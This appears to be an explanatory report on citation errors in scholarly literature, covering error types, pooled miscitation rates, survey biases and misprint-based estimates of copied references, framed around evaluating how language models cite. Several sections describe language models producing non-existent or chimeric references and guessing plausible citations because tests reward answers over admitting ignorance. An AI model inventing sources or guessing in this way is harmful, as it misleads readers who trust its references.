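# Measuring faithful source attribution when the training corpus already miscites

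## The kinds of citation error, and how a language model comes to cite

Source attribution means naming where a statement comes from. In scholarly writing, a *citation* is the mark in the text that ties a particular statement to a source, and a *reference* is the entry, usually in a list at the end, that identifies the source by its authors, title, venue, year and pages. Lin and Hung (2022) make the same distinction in *How to Reduce Errors and Improve Transparency by Using More Precise Citations*. Readers use both to check a statement without redoing the work behind it and to see who deserves the credit.

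Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write citations from text by people, who often cite badly. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) pooled 46 studies of medical writing and found that about one citation in six was wrong to some degree. Anyone measuring whether a model cites faithfully, meaning that its sources support its statements, has to account for the citation errors in the text it learned from.

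### One statement, four ways to fail

Suppose an article contains the sentence "A daily afternoon nap lowers blood pressure in older adults (Varga and Lindqvist 2011)". The reference list gives Varga, P. and Lindqvist, M. (2011), "Afternoon sleep and blood pressure after sixty", *Annals of Rest Medicine* 14, pages 201–209. The statement, authors and journal are fictitious. If the citation is correct, a reader who opens volume 14 at page 201 finds a trial in which Varga and Lindqvist had older adults nap every day and saw their blood pressure fall.

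If the reference list wrongly gives the pages as 291–299, that is a *bibliographic error*, a mistake in the details of a reference to a real source. Misspelt names and wrong years are also bibliographic errors. The reader can still find the trial in a minute by searching for its title. Many researchers call this a "citation error", a term that can easily be mistaken for a more serious kind of error.

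In the worse case, every detail of the reference is correct, but Varga and Lindqvist measured mood, not blood pressure. This is a *quotation error*, which means the source does not support the statement it is cited for. The term covers paraphrase as well as word-for-word quotation. Researchers usually grade such errors as major or minor, and Baethge and Jergas repeat an example of each from an early study by De Lacey and colleagues. The major error was a claim that immediate memory span is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, supported only by sources with no mention of the syndrome. The minor error was writing "42 patients" where the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications* divides both grades into types. An error is major if the source contradicts the statement, is unrelated to it or fails to substantiate it, and minor if the statement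 oversimplifies the source or misquotes a detail. For example, the sentence about "older adults" would oversimplify if the naps had worked only for people whose blood pressure was high to begin with.

How far a citation can simplify its source is a matter of judgement, even for the people who know the source best. In *How do authors perceive the way their work is cited?*, Wakeling, Paramita and Pinfield (2025) showed 2,648 researchers a real citation of their own work and asked them to assess it. Many of those who thought the citation oversimplified their article still called it appropriate.

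A third possibility is that Varga and Lindqvist do write in their introduction that naps lower blood pressure, but only because someone else's earlier trial found it. Citing them for the finding is an *empty citation*, in which the source only repeats what another source established. Baethge and Jergas, who call this a secondary quotation, consider it an error because the reader does not find the claim in its original form, the credit goes to the wrong people, and second-hand reports are often inaccurate. Wakeling and colleagues consider it a milder fault than citing a paper that fails to support the statement. Researchers who count empty citations as errors will report a higher error rate for the same articles than researchers who do not.

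Finally, the cited article may not exist. Volume 14 exists, but page 201 belongs to a paper on mattresses, and Varga and Lindqvist never wrote anything together. This is a *non-existent reference*, one to a work that nobody ever published. People invented references before machines began to. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* quotes a warning from F. J. Ingelfinger, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, that cited sources were "occasionally even imaginary". He gave this warning before researchers had begun to count such errors systematically.

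Non-existent references are rarely invented entirely. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, examined the reference lists of 50 survey papers on AI and found several references he calls "chimeric": each element is plausible and some come from real publications, but the combination describes a work that does not exist. One had the correct identifier of a real paper on arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, but its author list was invented and its title had the words "with GPT-4" added. This could arguably be counted as a bibliographic error, a badly damaged reference to a real paper. İlter did classify some entries that way, when the altered title or name still pointed clearly to one real work. Anyone who counts non-existent references has to decide how to separate them from bibliographic errors and state the criterion.

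### Which errors do harm, and which get caught

The citation errors that are easiest to catch are generally not the most damaging. Bibliographic details have a correct value on record. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, point out that an author list either matches the published byline or does not. Whether a cited work exists is also a yes-or-no question, so Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, could use a program to search large databases of published work for the titles of 111 million references.

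Zhao and colleagues estimate that most non-existent references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, even though such references can be checked. They also traced preprints from bioRxiv, a similar server for biology, to their journal versions and found that most of the non-existent references remained after peer review. Automated checks can miss faulty references and flag real ones. The identifier of the chimeric entry with "GPT-4" in its title leads to a real paper, so looking it up appears to confirm the entry, and an automated comparison of author names flagged only two of the nine chimeras that İlter found. A failed search does not prove that a reference is invented. In the first version of the audit, İlter mistook identifiers that had broken during text extraction for signs of invented references. İlter corrected the result after checking the papers' source files, where none of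 the suspect references that could be traced was fabricated.

To detect a quotation error, somebody has to open the source, find the relevant passage and judge whether it supports the statement, yet nothing in the reference suggests a need to check. Readers who do not check give the claim the authority of a real study that never made it. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* identifies physicians and the general public as especially vulnerable, since they seldom know the narrow field well enough to notice the error. Misquoted authors are best placed to notice, but they mostly do nothing about it. Of the researchers that Wakeling and colleagues surveyed, 46.4% had come across an inappropriate citation of their work and done nothing, while 11.3% had ever taken any action.

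An empty citation is harder still to spot, because a reader who opens the source finds the statement there. The harm builds up over many papers, since one nap trial and ten articles that repeat it can look like eleven pieces of evidence. *Significance and implications of accurate and proper citations in clinical research studies* calls this process "amplification", in which a belief spreads without new primary data.

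The damage these errors do to science is less certain than the tone of the literature suggests. Baethge and Jergas concede that there is little firm evidence on the consequences. They also note that a wrong citation does not make a claim false, and that correctly citing an invalid study does not make a claim true. Naps may lower blood pressure whether or not Varga and Lindqvist measured it. A model can therefore do well on a test of citations and badly on a test of facts, or the reverse.

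### How a model learns to write citations

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Developers first *pretrain* it on a very large collection of documents. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes the usual objective as predicting the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from the tokens before it. For example, given the string "lowers blood pressure in older adults (Varga and", the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows in the document. If that token is "Lindqvist", the penalty is about 3.9 when the model gave it a probability of 2%, and about 0.1 when the model gave it 90%. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the sum of these penalties over the whole collection.

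When somebody later uses the model, it picks a token according to its probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. It produces citations the same way it produces any other text. The penalty during pretraining doesn't depend on whether Varga and Lindqvist measured blood pressure, so the model is trained to predict quotation errors in the same way as sound citations.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that fitting a model to text in this way can be expected to produce errors even if the text contains none. They argue that generating valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones. When a fact follows no pattern, such as a stranger's birthday, a model that has not seen it cannot tell which statements about it are valid. An article's page range seems to be such a fact. They expect even higher error rates when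 the training text does contain errors, but their proof assumes error-free text and does not cover this case. They also argue that later stages of training do not remove the problem, because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know". On such tests, guessing a plausible reference gives a better expected score than admitting ignorance.

Citations reach the model through papers and pages about papers, which make up a good part of its training data. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents the pretraining data of one openly released model in detail. Of roughly 5.9 trillion tokens, web pages supply 76.1%, academic PDFs 13.6% (about 84 million documents), arXiv papers in their original LaTeX source 0.86%, and Wikipedia with its sister project Wikibooks 0.04%. Many of the web pages, such as news stories, health advice and blog posts, also cite research. The developers removed duplicate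 documents and, from the web pages, repeated passages of 500 bytes or more. A single reference is usually shorter than that, so a reference repeated in hundreds of different papers would mostly remain, whether or not it is correct.

Some developers change the citations in their training text. *MEDITRON-70B* (2023), which describes a medical language model, reports that its developers removed the bibliographies from their training papers and replaced each in-text citation with a short summary of the cited paper. They worried that a model trained on the raw text might learn to end its sentences with reference numbers that point to nothing. What a model can learn about citing therefore depends on how developers clean the text as well as on how its authors cited.

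### Citing from memory and citing from documents

In *closed-book citing*, a model answers a request such as "Do naps lower blood pressure? Give a source" using only its parameters. It reconstructs anything it says about Varga and Lindqvist from patterns in its training text, and any of the four failures can occur. The alternative is *retrieval*, in which a search system finds documents and gives them to the model.

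*Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveyed 134 papers on text generation with evidence and counted 126 approaches that bring in outside documents and 25 that rely on the model's parameters. Systems that use outside documents most often search first, and the model then writes its answer with the results in its context. Some have the model write first and then look for a source to fit each sentence. A few let the model decide to search while it is writing, and in other cases the user supplies the documents. A source found after a sentence was written may support it, but the sentence did not come from that source, which counts against the citation under any standard that requires a source to be the statement's origin as well as its support.

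In practice the two modes overlap. Rao and Callison-Burch asked three models with web search switched on (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) for the references to 931 papers, some famous, some obscure and some newer than the models' training data. Accuracy was much lower for the newest papers than for the famous ones, whereas it should have been about the same for all three groups if search made up for everything the models had not memorised. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that the models still depend heavily on memory. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because very new papers are also harder for a search engine to find, and their own follow-up check suggests that slow indexing explains part of the drop.

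Retrieval makes non-existent references easier to avoid, because the system can copy the details from a document it holds. It protects less against the other failures. For example, a retrieved review article may misquote the nap trial, and a model that copies the review's sentence and citation repeats the quotation error without having read the trial.

### Why there is no obvious yardstick

An evaluator can check a model's answers to ordinary factual questions against a trusted key. For citations, the natural key would be the scholarly literature, but some of its citations are wrong, at a rate researchers have measured.

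Kalai and colleagues observe that the ideal pretrained model would match the distribution of its training text exactly. If a share *e* of the citations in that text are wrong, this model would also get a share *e* wrong. It would fail a zero-error test at the human rate, despite doing exactly what it was trained to do. Zero errors can still be the right goal for a product, but counting errors doesn't separate those the model learned from its training text from those it made up, or show whether a human author would have done better. The zero-error standard also assumes a settled line between a fair simplification and an error, and the researchers surveyed by Wakeling and colleagues did not agree on one.

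The other response is to score a model by its agreement with published papers. If they cite Varga and Lindqvist for the nap finding, the model should too. This rewards the model for repeating established mistakes. For example, psychologists use the inverse efficiency score to combine speed and accuracy in an experiment, dividing the mean response time on correct trials by the proportion of correct answers. Liesefeld, Christie and Janczyk (2026), in *Telephone Games*, checked the 1978 chapter by Townsend and Ashby that is commonly cited for the score and found neither the name nor the formula. The ratio appears in a 1983 book by Townsend and Ashby, who present it as an illustration without endorsing it for general use. In 2023 alone, 19 papers cited the 1978 chapter for the measure, and a model that made the same mistake would score well for agreeing with them.

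A majority vote among the citing papers does not help either. *Stepwise surgical management of rectal foreign bodies* reports that four later publications misquoted the field's most cited analysis of when removal without surgery fails. All four presented factors that were not statistically significant, such as the size of the object, as predictors of failure. Only three publications quoted the analysis correctly, so scoring by majority would mark a model wrong for representing the original accurately.

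A third option is to hold a model to the error rate of human authors. That requires knowing the rate, and the measured rate depends a good deal on who judged the citations and what they counted as an error.

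## Estimating how often human authors misrepresent their sources

Researchers have been measuring quotation errors since 1985, when De Lacey and colleagues compared statements in general medical journals with the sources behind them. Later teams have used much the same method, sampling citations and asking people who know the field to grade each statement against its source. The error rates they report run from about 4% to over 40%. Some of this range reflects real differences between journals, but a good part comes from which denominator the researchers chose, which faults they counted and who did the judging.

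### Checking a sample of citations

Estimated error rates can depend heavily on which journals researchers sample. In *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* (2017), Scott Mogull reviewed 15 studies that set out to represent medicine or one of its specialties. Researchers picked journals at random in only one of these studies, and picked journals they considered representative in the rest. Davids and colleagues sampled four orthopaedic journals from 2007–8 and reported an error rate of 38%, while Luo and colleagues sampled five from 2009 and reported 20%. The teams found similar rates in the two journals they both sampled (22.8% and 20.0% for one, 15.8% and 16.2% for the other), so most of the gap must have come from the journals that only one team sampled.

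The researchers draw citations from the chosen journals, usually at random. De Lacey and colleagues drew theirs from the running text, but most later teams drew entries from the reference lists and then looked up where the article cites them, which complicates the later arithmetic.

The checker must then obtain each source and find the relevant passage. Smith and Cumberledge did this for 250 citations in *Quotation Errors in General Science Journals* (2020). Cumberledge told Times Higher Education that few of the references gave page numbers, and that one led to an old, 1,000-page edition of a medical textbook. Some sources can't be found. In *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (2015), Jergas and Baethge subtracted untraceable references from the total before calculating a rate. This rule excludes non-existent references, so we can learn little about invented sources from the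 human rates in this literature. An evaluator who applied the same rule to an AI system would remove its worst citations before calculating its error rate.

The graders then decide whether the source supports the statement and, if not, whether the error is minor or major. Mogull gives an example of a major error in which an article claimed that the blood lead levels of its human subjects were below those usually associated with kidney failure. The source was a study of rats, whose kidney damage had persisted after their lead levels returned to normal. In one of the minor errors, an article stated that vitamin A levels in the blood had no association with later cancer, but the source had covered only breast cancer. A stricter grader could well call that error major. Graders also need a rule for statements that no source literally supports. When an article says that psychiatrists have long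 debated some question and cites two contributions to the debate, the long history of the debate need not appear in either source. In an earlier study, Baethge and Mertens did not count such citations as errors.

Because grading takes judgement, careful teams have two people grade each citation independently and then settle their disagreements. How often the two agree is a measure of how reliable the grades are, but the raw percentage flatters them. Most citations are sound, so two graders who approve of nearly everything will nearly always agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

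κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of citations on which the graders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each grade. Suppose each grader calls 20% of citations wrong, and they agree on 90%. By chance they would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

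Baethge and Jergas found kappa values in only seven of the 46 studies they pooled. The average was 0.73, which is good agreement by convention. Raters probably agree less on minor errors. Reddy and colleagues, the only team in the 2015 review to report kappa separately for major and minor errors, got 0.26 for minor ones.

### The pooled estimate for medicine

The 46 studies appeared between 1985 and 2024 and cover 22 medical fields. They examined 32,074 quotations, the usual term in this literature for citations whose content someone has checked. Baethge and Jergas estimate that 16.9% of quotations were wrong (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%). They estimate that 8.0% of all quotations had major errors and 7.8% had minor errors. These two figures do not add up to 16.9%, partly because only 36 of the studies reported major and minor errors separately.

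The confidence interval is narrow because it describes the average across studies, not the error rate in any particular set of journals. Baethge and Jergas expect the result of a new, comparable study to fall between 5% and 46%, their 95% prediction interval. An error rate of 8% or 35% in a sample of a few journals would therefore not be unusual.

They also tested for a change in the rate between the 1980s and 2022 and found none. The fitted trend is almost flat, but it is uncertain enough that a rate of 17% could have fallen to about 13% over ten years or risen to about 20%. Journals with a higher impact factor (a measure of how often other articles cite a journal) had somewhat fewer errors, but the correlation was weak (−0.25).

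### Why 25% became 17%

In their 2015 review, the same two researchers had put the total error rate at 25.4%, based on 28 studies. Two years later, Mogull estimated 14.5% from 15 studies, most of which were also in the 2015 review. The estimates differ because the reviews used different denominators, not because authors had become more careful.

Most of the original studies calculated the error rate by dividing the number of errors in the text by the number of entries in the reference list, and reported the result as a percentage. Suppose an article lists the nap trial by Varga and Lindqvist once but cites it in three places, and one of the three misrepresents it. A third of the citations are wrong, but this method counts one error for one reference, or 100%.

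Researchers in the 15 studies Mogull reviewed found 804 errors in the 3,337 references they had selected, or 0.241 errors per reference, which is close to the older estimates. Four of the studies had also counted the citations in the text, which averaged 1.66 per reference. Mogull used this ratio to estimate the missing counts, which brought the total to 5,535 citations and the error rate to 14.5%. In 2025, Baethge and Jergas made a similar correction, with a ratio of 1.56, for the 22 studies that had not counted citations. Applying it to the 28 studies from their earlier review lowered the error rate from 25.4% to 17.0%. The correction therefore explains nearly all of the difference between their two estimates.

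The correction may also lower the error rate too much. Dividing by the number of citations is right if the researchers graded every citation and counted every error, but many teams recorded at most one error per reference. Suppose the true error rate is 20% and each reference has exactly two citations. If errors are independent, 36% of the references have at least one wrong citation, and halving that gives 18%, which is slightly too low. If the researchers graded only the first citation of each reference, they would find the correct rate of 20%, and halving it would give 10%. Something like this seems to have happened to the study of ophthalmology journals by Buchan and colleagues. According to Mogull, they reported the result for the first citation of each reference, and 50 of 200 (25%) were wrong. The correction lowers this to 15.1%.

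The pooled data fit this suspicion. Baethge and Jergas found an error rate of 21.5% in the studies that needed no correction and 12.7% in those that did. Mogull's table shows a similar difference, with 367 errors in 1,720 citations (21%) across the five studies with an actual count of citations and 11% across the ten with an estimated count. The two reviews share many studies, so this is not independent confirmation. Baethge and Jergas take the difference as a sign that their estimate is conservative. Mogull suspects that his own is slightly too high because several teams recorded only the worst error for each reference, but that practice distorts the severity of the errors more than their number. The two groups of studies may differ in other ways, but a rate of around 20% per citation would fit the medical evidence about as well as 17%.

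### Which faults count

Reviewers also report severity differently. Mogull classed 64.8% of errors as major, which amounts to 9.4% of all citations, close to the 8.0% of all citations that Baethge and Jergas reported. Teams clearly differ in what they count as major, since major errors made up 44% of all errors in one study in Mogull's review and 94% in another.

Whether an error is major or minor in this sense does not determine how much it matters to the citing article's argument. Baethge and Jergas summarise a study of psychiatric articles in which Baethge tried to measure this importance. He rated 21% of the wrong citations as highly important to the message of the article that made them, 74% as moderately important and 5% as negligible.

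Empty citations, which point to a second-hand report, change the total further. Mogull left them out of his 14.5% figure and estimated their rate separately, at 10.4%. Baethge and Jergas, who followed each original team's approach, estimated the rate of empty citations at 5.3%. In individual studies, that rate ranges from 2% to 25%. Lukić and colleagues found that 52 of 272 citations in anatomy journals misrepresented the source and another 65 were empty. The error rate in their sample is 19% under Mogull's rule and 43% if empty citations count as errors.

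Smith and Cumberledge checked 250 citations, taken evenly from five prestigious journals including *Nature* and *Science*, and found that 25% were faulty, with a sampling error of about five points either way. According to Times Higher Education, about half of the faulty citations (12.9% of the sample) were "impossible to substantiate", meaning that no outside source could have backed the statement. Most medical researchers do not use this category. Cumberledge's example is a paper whose whole methods section is a sentence saying that the authors used the same methods as an earlier paper. The earlier paper cannot show whether the later authors followed its methods. That is a fair complaint about reporting, but it is a different fault from misrepresenting a source. Without this category the rate is about 12%, made up of unsubstantiated statements (8.5 points) and partly unsubstantiated ones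 (3.6 points).

The same two researchers, with Benjamin Riley, later examined five history journals and found an error rate of 24%. Their dataset, *Selected Citations from American Historical Review, Economic History Review, Isis* (Cumberledge, Smith and Riley, 2021), grades whether the source fully substantiates, partly substantiates or does not substantiate the statement. It also records whether each citation stands alone or in a group, which is useful because readers often can't tell what each source is meant to support when a statement cites several.

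In psychology, Cobb and colleagues checked a much larger sample for *The problem of miscitation in psychological science* (2023), covering 3,347 claims from 89 articles in eight leading journals. They judged that 81.2% of the claims were accurate, 9.3% left out important nuances, and 9.5% completely mischaracterised the earlier findings. The total error rate of about 19% is lower than in the general science and history journals and a little above the pooled figure for medicine. The rate of serious errors is close to that in medicine.

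*Cognitive biases and research miscitations*, a systematic review of over 1,400 papers, puts the rate at 44.8%, the highest of the recent figures. This is just inside the prediction interval for a single medical study, but too far above the other broad estimates to be a good default.

### Who judges

In nearly all of this work, researchers graded citations of other people's articles, but Wakeling and colleagues asked the cited authors themselves. They collected 765,380 citations from open-access articles published between 2018 and 2020, removed self-citations, and drew one citation at random from each section of each article. In mid-2022 they emailed corresponding authors, asking each about one citation of their work. Of the 2,648 who replied, 16.6% disagreed that the citation was appropriate.

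The striking agreement with the 16.9% from medicine depends on which survey question is used. Wakeling and colleagues also asked whether the cited article supported the statement. Of the respondents, 62.4% said it did so fully, 29.5% said partially, 6.5% said the two were unrelated, and 1.6% said their article contradicted the statement. The same people judging the same citations thus give an error rate of 8.1% if only unrelated and contradicted statements count as errors, and 37.6% if partial support counts too. Wakeling and colleagues chose the question about appropriateness as the best match for earlier research. That is defensible, but an author can find a citation inappropriate for reasons other than accuracy, for example because a different article would have been better to cite.

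Wakeling and colleagues sent 127,928 invitations and received 2,648 replies, a response rate of 2.1%. With that many replies, the margin of error from chance is only about 1.4 percentage points either way, but who chose to reply could matter much more. If authors with a poor citation were 1.8 times as likely to reply as the rest, a true rate of 10% would show up as 16.6%. If they were half as likely, a true rate of about 28% would produce the same figure. Wakeling and colleagues put the low response down mainly to email systems that blocked the invitations or marked them as spam. That would be fairly harmless, since spam filtering doesn't depend on the quality of a citation. But some authors may have opened the questionnaire and closed it because they had nothing to object to, while those with a grievance had a reason to finish.

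The sampling, however, could have lowered the estimate. Each section of an article contributed one citation, so an introduction with many references counted no more than a methods section with three. Authors were less likely to call background citations appropriate (68.9%) than citations of methods, tools or data (75.9%). If background citations cluster in introductions, as one would expect, a simple random sample of citations would have produced a somewhat higher error rate.

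The survey found no statistically significant difference between disciplines. Rates ranged from 13.1% in the physical and environmental sciences to 20.4% in engineering and technology, but the latter group had only 98 respondents, so its margin of error is about eight points either way. Four in five respondents worked in the life or health sciences. The result is evidence against very large differences between fields but does not rule out moderate ones.

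Pavlovic and colleagues also involved the cited authors and arrived at a much lower figure. According to Wakeling and colleagues, the team examined 7,438 citations of 27 highly cited biomedical articles that its members had written. Three members checked each citation and consulted the cited article's first author only when they suspected an error. The total error rate was 9.2%. The design probably contributed to the low rate, because an author who sees only the suspicious citations can clear some of them but cannot add any that the first readers missed. Highly cited articles may also be better known, and so harder to get wrong.

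Well-known publications are misrepresented too. Wakeling and colleagues list several studies that each follow a single publication through the literature, with error rates from 7.8% for a guideline on brain-imaging research to 98% for a commentary on the Newcastle–Ottawa scale, a checklist for judging the quality of observational studies. The commentary criticised the scale, but nearly everyone who paraphrased it cited it as support for using the scale. Such studies are useful for tracing how a particular error spreads, but researchers often pick a publication because they have noticed people misquoting it, so Baethge and Jergas left these studies out of their pooled estimate.

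### One in six citations is not one in six papers

A rate's meaning can also change after publication. Schneider (2025) links to Jeffrey Brainard's article on the subject for ScienceInsider, the news service of *Science*, and the article's web address contains the words "one in six scientific papers mischaracterize work they cite". Schneider, who studies quotation errors, mentions that Baethge and Jergas's meta-analysis was not yet out at the time. The "one in six" is therefore presumably the survey's 16.6%, which is a share of citations rather than of papers.

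The two units lead to very different conclusions. If each citation has a probability *e* of being wrong, and errors are independent, the probability that a paper with *n* citations contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

Wakeling and colleagues quote an average of 34 references per social science article. If an article cites each reference once and *e* = 0.166, the probability that it contains at least one error is 1 − 0.834³⁴, or 99.8%. The average article would contain between five and six errors. If only major errors count, at 8.0% per citation, the probability of at least one is 94%.

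Errors are surely not independent, since a careless author will make several in the same paper. Clustering lowers the share of papers affected, but the share stays high even when clustering is strong. Suppose the error rate varies from paper to paper around the same average of 16.6%, following a beta distribution (a standard way to model a probability that varies). If the correlation between two citations in the same paper is 0.1, about 92% of papers contain an error. If it is 0.3, which is strong clustering, about 70% do. With this average, "one in six papers" would be true only if every citation in those papers were wrong and every citation in the others were right.

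A direct measurement would be better than these calculations. Baethge and Jergas planned to report the share of articles with at least one quotation error, but dropped the plan because many of the original studies had not recorded it.

### Choosing a figure

The right rate depends on the question, and the table gives the best available one for five common questions.

| Question | Figure to use | Caution |
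|---|---|---|
| How likely is a citation in a medical article to be wrong in any way? | 16.9% (Baethge and Jergas) | Could be nearer 20%; a particular set of journals may fall anywhere from 5% to 46% |
| How likely is it to misrepresent the source seriously? | 8.0% (Baethge and Jergas) | Teams draw the line between major and minor differently |
| How often do authors, across disciplines, object to the way a paper cites them? | 16.6% (Wakeling and colleagues) | Only 2.1% of the authors replied |
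| How many errors should an editor expect per 100 entries in a reference list? | About 25 (Jergas and Baethge) | Not a percentage of citations |
| How many papers contain at least one error? | Most of them | Calculated from the rate per citation, with assumptions about clustering |

None of these figures is a good estimate of the share of wrong citations in a language model's training text. The rate per citation is the right kind of number, because a model learns from each citation as written. But the studies sampled journal articles, mostly medical ones, and Baethge and Jergas excluded research on quotation accuracy on the web. Web pages made up about three quarters of the pretraining data for Olmo 3, and these studies did not measure how accurately such pages cite their sources. For the scholarly part of the data, a range of 10% to 25% is easier to defend than any single figure.

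A human baseline for an AI system should come from human citations graded in the same way as the model's, with the same judges and the same rules for minor errors, empty citations and sources that nobody can find. It should not be taken from the table. In the survey by Wakeling and colleagues, a different rule for partial support alone moved the error rate from 8% to 38%, and the gap between model and human authors could easily be smaller than that difference.

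## Estimating how many citations are copied unread

An error rate of about one citation in six doesn't show where the errors come from. Authors who misread their sources independently will make different mistakes, but if authors copy citations from one another, a single mistake can end up in hundreds of papers. A language model trained on those papers will then be trained on the same mistake hundreds of times. Authors seldom disclose that they copied a reference, so researchers have looked for evidence of copying in misprinted citations.

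### Counting copies through misprints

Suppose an article gives the pages of the nap trial by Varga and Lindqvist as 291–299 instead of 201–209. This could be a typing error. But if thirty later articles also give 291–299, most of their authors must have copied the reference from somebody else's list, since they probably did not all make the same error independently.

*Read before you cite!* (Simkin and Roychowdhury, 2002) turned this idea into an estimate of how many authors read what they cite. The study used a citation database to examine citations of a 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless. Of about 4,300 citations, 196 contained a misprint in the volume, page number or year. There were only 45 distinct misprints among them, and the most common, a wrong page number, appeared 78 times.

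Let *T* be the number of misprinted citations and *D* the number of distinct misprints. Then *T* − *D* = 151 citations repeat a misprint that was already in print. The other 45 introduced a new one, and since nothing shows that their authors copied, Simkin and Roychowdhury began by assuming that they had read the paper. The share of readers, *R*, is then

*R* ≈ *D*/*T* = 45/196 ≈ 0.23

This calculation treats all 45 as readers, but some of them may also have copied the reference and mistyped it. It also relies on a biased sample. Readers can only introduce misprints, while copiers can also inherit them, so copiers make up a larger share of misprinted citations than of all citations. If readers and copiers mistype equally often, and 23% of all citers read the paper, then only about 10 of the 45 new misprints came from readers, which is about 5% of the 196 misprinted citations.

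The two faults cancel out, as Simkin and Roychowdhury explain in *An introduction to the theory of citing*. They treat a misprint as a label that makes it possible to count a citation's copies. The 45 distinct misprints led to 151 copies, including copies of copies, which is 151/45 ≈ 3.4 each. Authors who copy a reference generally don't know whether it contains a misprint, so a correct reference should have as many copies, on average, as a misprinted one. That includes the references that authors took from the paper itself. For every author who read the paper there are then 3.4 who copied, and

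*R* = 1/(1 + 3.4) ≈ 0.23

which is the same figure as before.

The 3.4 covers only accurate copies, however. An author who copies a reference and adds a new misprint looks like the start of a new line. With *N* citations in total, the chance of a new misprint is about *D*/*N*, or 1%, and allowing for it gives

*R* = (*D*/*T*) × (*N* − *T*)/(*N* − *D*) = (45/196) × (4,104/4,255) ≈ 0.22

Both versions assume that the proportion of misprints had settled by the time of the count. But the earliest citations were presumably correct, and a misprint that appeared late had little time to spread. This makes the number of copies per misprint too low and the estimated proportion of readers too high. When Simkin and Roychowdhury allowed for this, *R* fell to 0.17. The distortion is worst for papers that hardly anyone reads. By their formula, dividing *D* by *T* would have given about 12% even if nobody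 had read the 1973 paper. Their headline figure of about 20% of citers reading the original lies between the two corrected estimates.

### Twelve famous papers

The 1973 paper could have been unusual, so Simkin and Roychowdhury examined twelve well-known physics papers, including that one, in *Stochastic modeling of citation slips* (2005). The ratio *D*/*T* ranged from 12% to 58% for individual papers. Of the 914 misprints across all twelve, 248 were distinct, or 27%.

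Simkin and Roychowdhury also simulated how misprints spread. In their model, each new author finds the reference in a randomly chosen earlier paper, then either takes the details from the original, with probability *R*, or copies them, with probability 1 − *R*. In either case, the author may add a new misprint. The researchers tried different values of *R* and recorded how often each produced the observed number of misprints. The resulting estimates of *R* ranged from 10% to 49%. When they assumed one value for all twelve papers, the median estimate was 18%, with a 95% probability that the true value was below 34%. They concluded that authors copy about 70–90% of citations from other reference lists.

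The wide range between papers could be due to chance. A misprint that happens to appear early can spread widely, and the twelve counts are consistent with a value of 20% for every paper.

All twelve papers are famous because only a heavily cited paper collects enough misprints to count. Authors are more likely to come across an obscure paper directly, since few reference lists mention it. Simkin and Roychowdhury's model allows for this and predicts that about 40% of citers read a paper with ten citations. Based on data from the journal *Physical Review D*, it predicts 33% for citations in general.

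### How well the estimate holds up

Within days of the first paper, Stegmann (2002) pointed out in a mailing-list post, also titled *Read before you cite!*, that the database could have introduced misprints of its own. The most common misprint gave page 118 instead of page 1181. Stegmann opened five of the papers listed with this misprint and found that three had printed the correct page. Simkin and Roychowdhury later checked 88 supposedly misprinted citations against the printed articles and found that 16 (18%) were correct. They considered this error rate acceptable.

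Five papers are too few to tell how many of the 78 cases the database caused. But even if we discard that misprint, the remaining 118 misprinted citations contain 44 distinct misprints, which puts *R* at 37%, so most of them would still be copies.

Authors might also repeat a misprint by chance, because some slips are easier to make than others. About two thirds of the distinct misprints had a single wrong digit, a missing or extra digit, or two adjacent digits swapped. A typical reference offers more than fifty chances for such a slip. Simkin and Roychowdhury calculate that a misprint with a probability of one in fifty should appear about four times among 196, but the most common one appeared 78 times. For chance to explain that, about 40% of all misprints would have to take the same form. They call this extremely unlikely, and for people typing references it surely is, but a database fault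 that cuts off the last digit could easily have that effect. The most common misprint is therefore the weakest evidence of copying, even though it is the most striking.

Authors also repeat their own misprints from one paper to the next. Simkin and Roychowdhury counted repetitions by the same authors only once, which removed 39 of the 196 misprints and raised the simple estimate from 23% to 29%. Removing another 18% for database errors would raise it to about 35%, if the two corrections do not overlap and the number of distinct misprints stays at 45. That would still mean authors copied about two thirds of the references.

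### Copying a reference after reading the paper

Even a perfect count of copied references would not show how many papers went unread. Muir (2002) wrote in the *New Scientist* article *Scientists exposed as sloppy reporters* that most scientists "do not bother to read the original". In *Sloppy Science*, a blogger at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy called this a fallacy. The blogger had often read a paper one day and looked up its bibliographic details elsewhere on another, and a misprint copied that way does not show whether the citer read the paper.

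Simkin and Roychowdhury had anticipated the objection. They argued that before the internet, typing a reference from the original took about as much effort as copying it from a list, so an author who had the paper had little reason to copy. They also argued that anyone who used a misprinted reference to find the paper would probably have noticed the mistake. In the 2005 paper they also appealed to Occam's razor, but conceded that they could not rigorously prove that copiers had not read the cited paper.

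These replies are only partly convincing. The argument about effort works for authors with the paper on their desk, but not for those who read it in a library months earlier. Occam's razor is little help either, because it is ordinary to read a paper and later copy its reference. On the other hand, Simkin and Roychowdhury defined a "reader" generously, as anyone who took the details from the original or another trusted source, so an author who looked up the reference in a reliable database without opening the paper would count. The misprints therefore give a fair idea of how many references authors copied, but the share of papers they had not read could be lower or higher than the share they copied.

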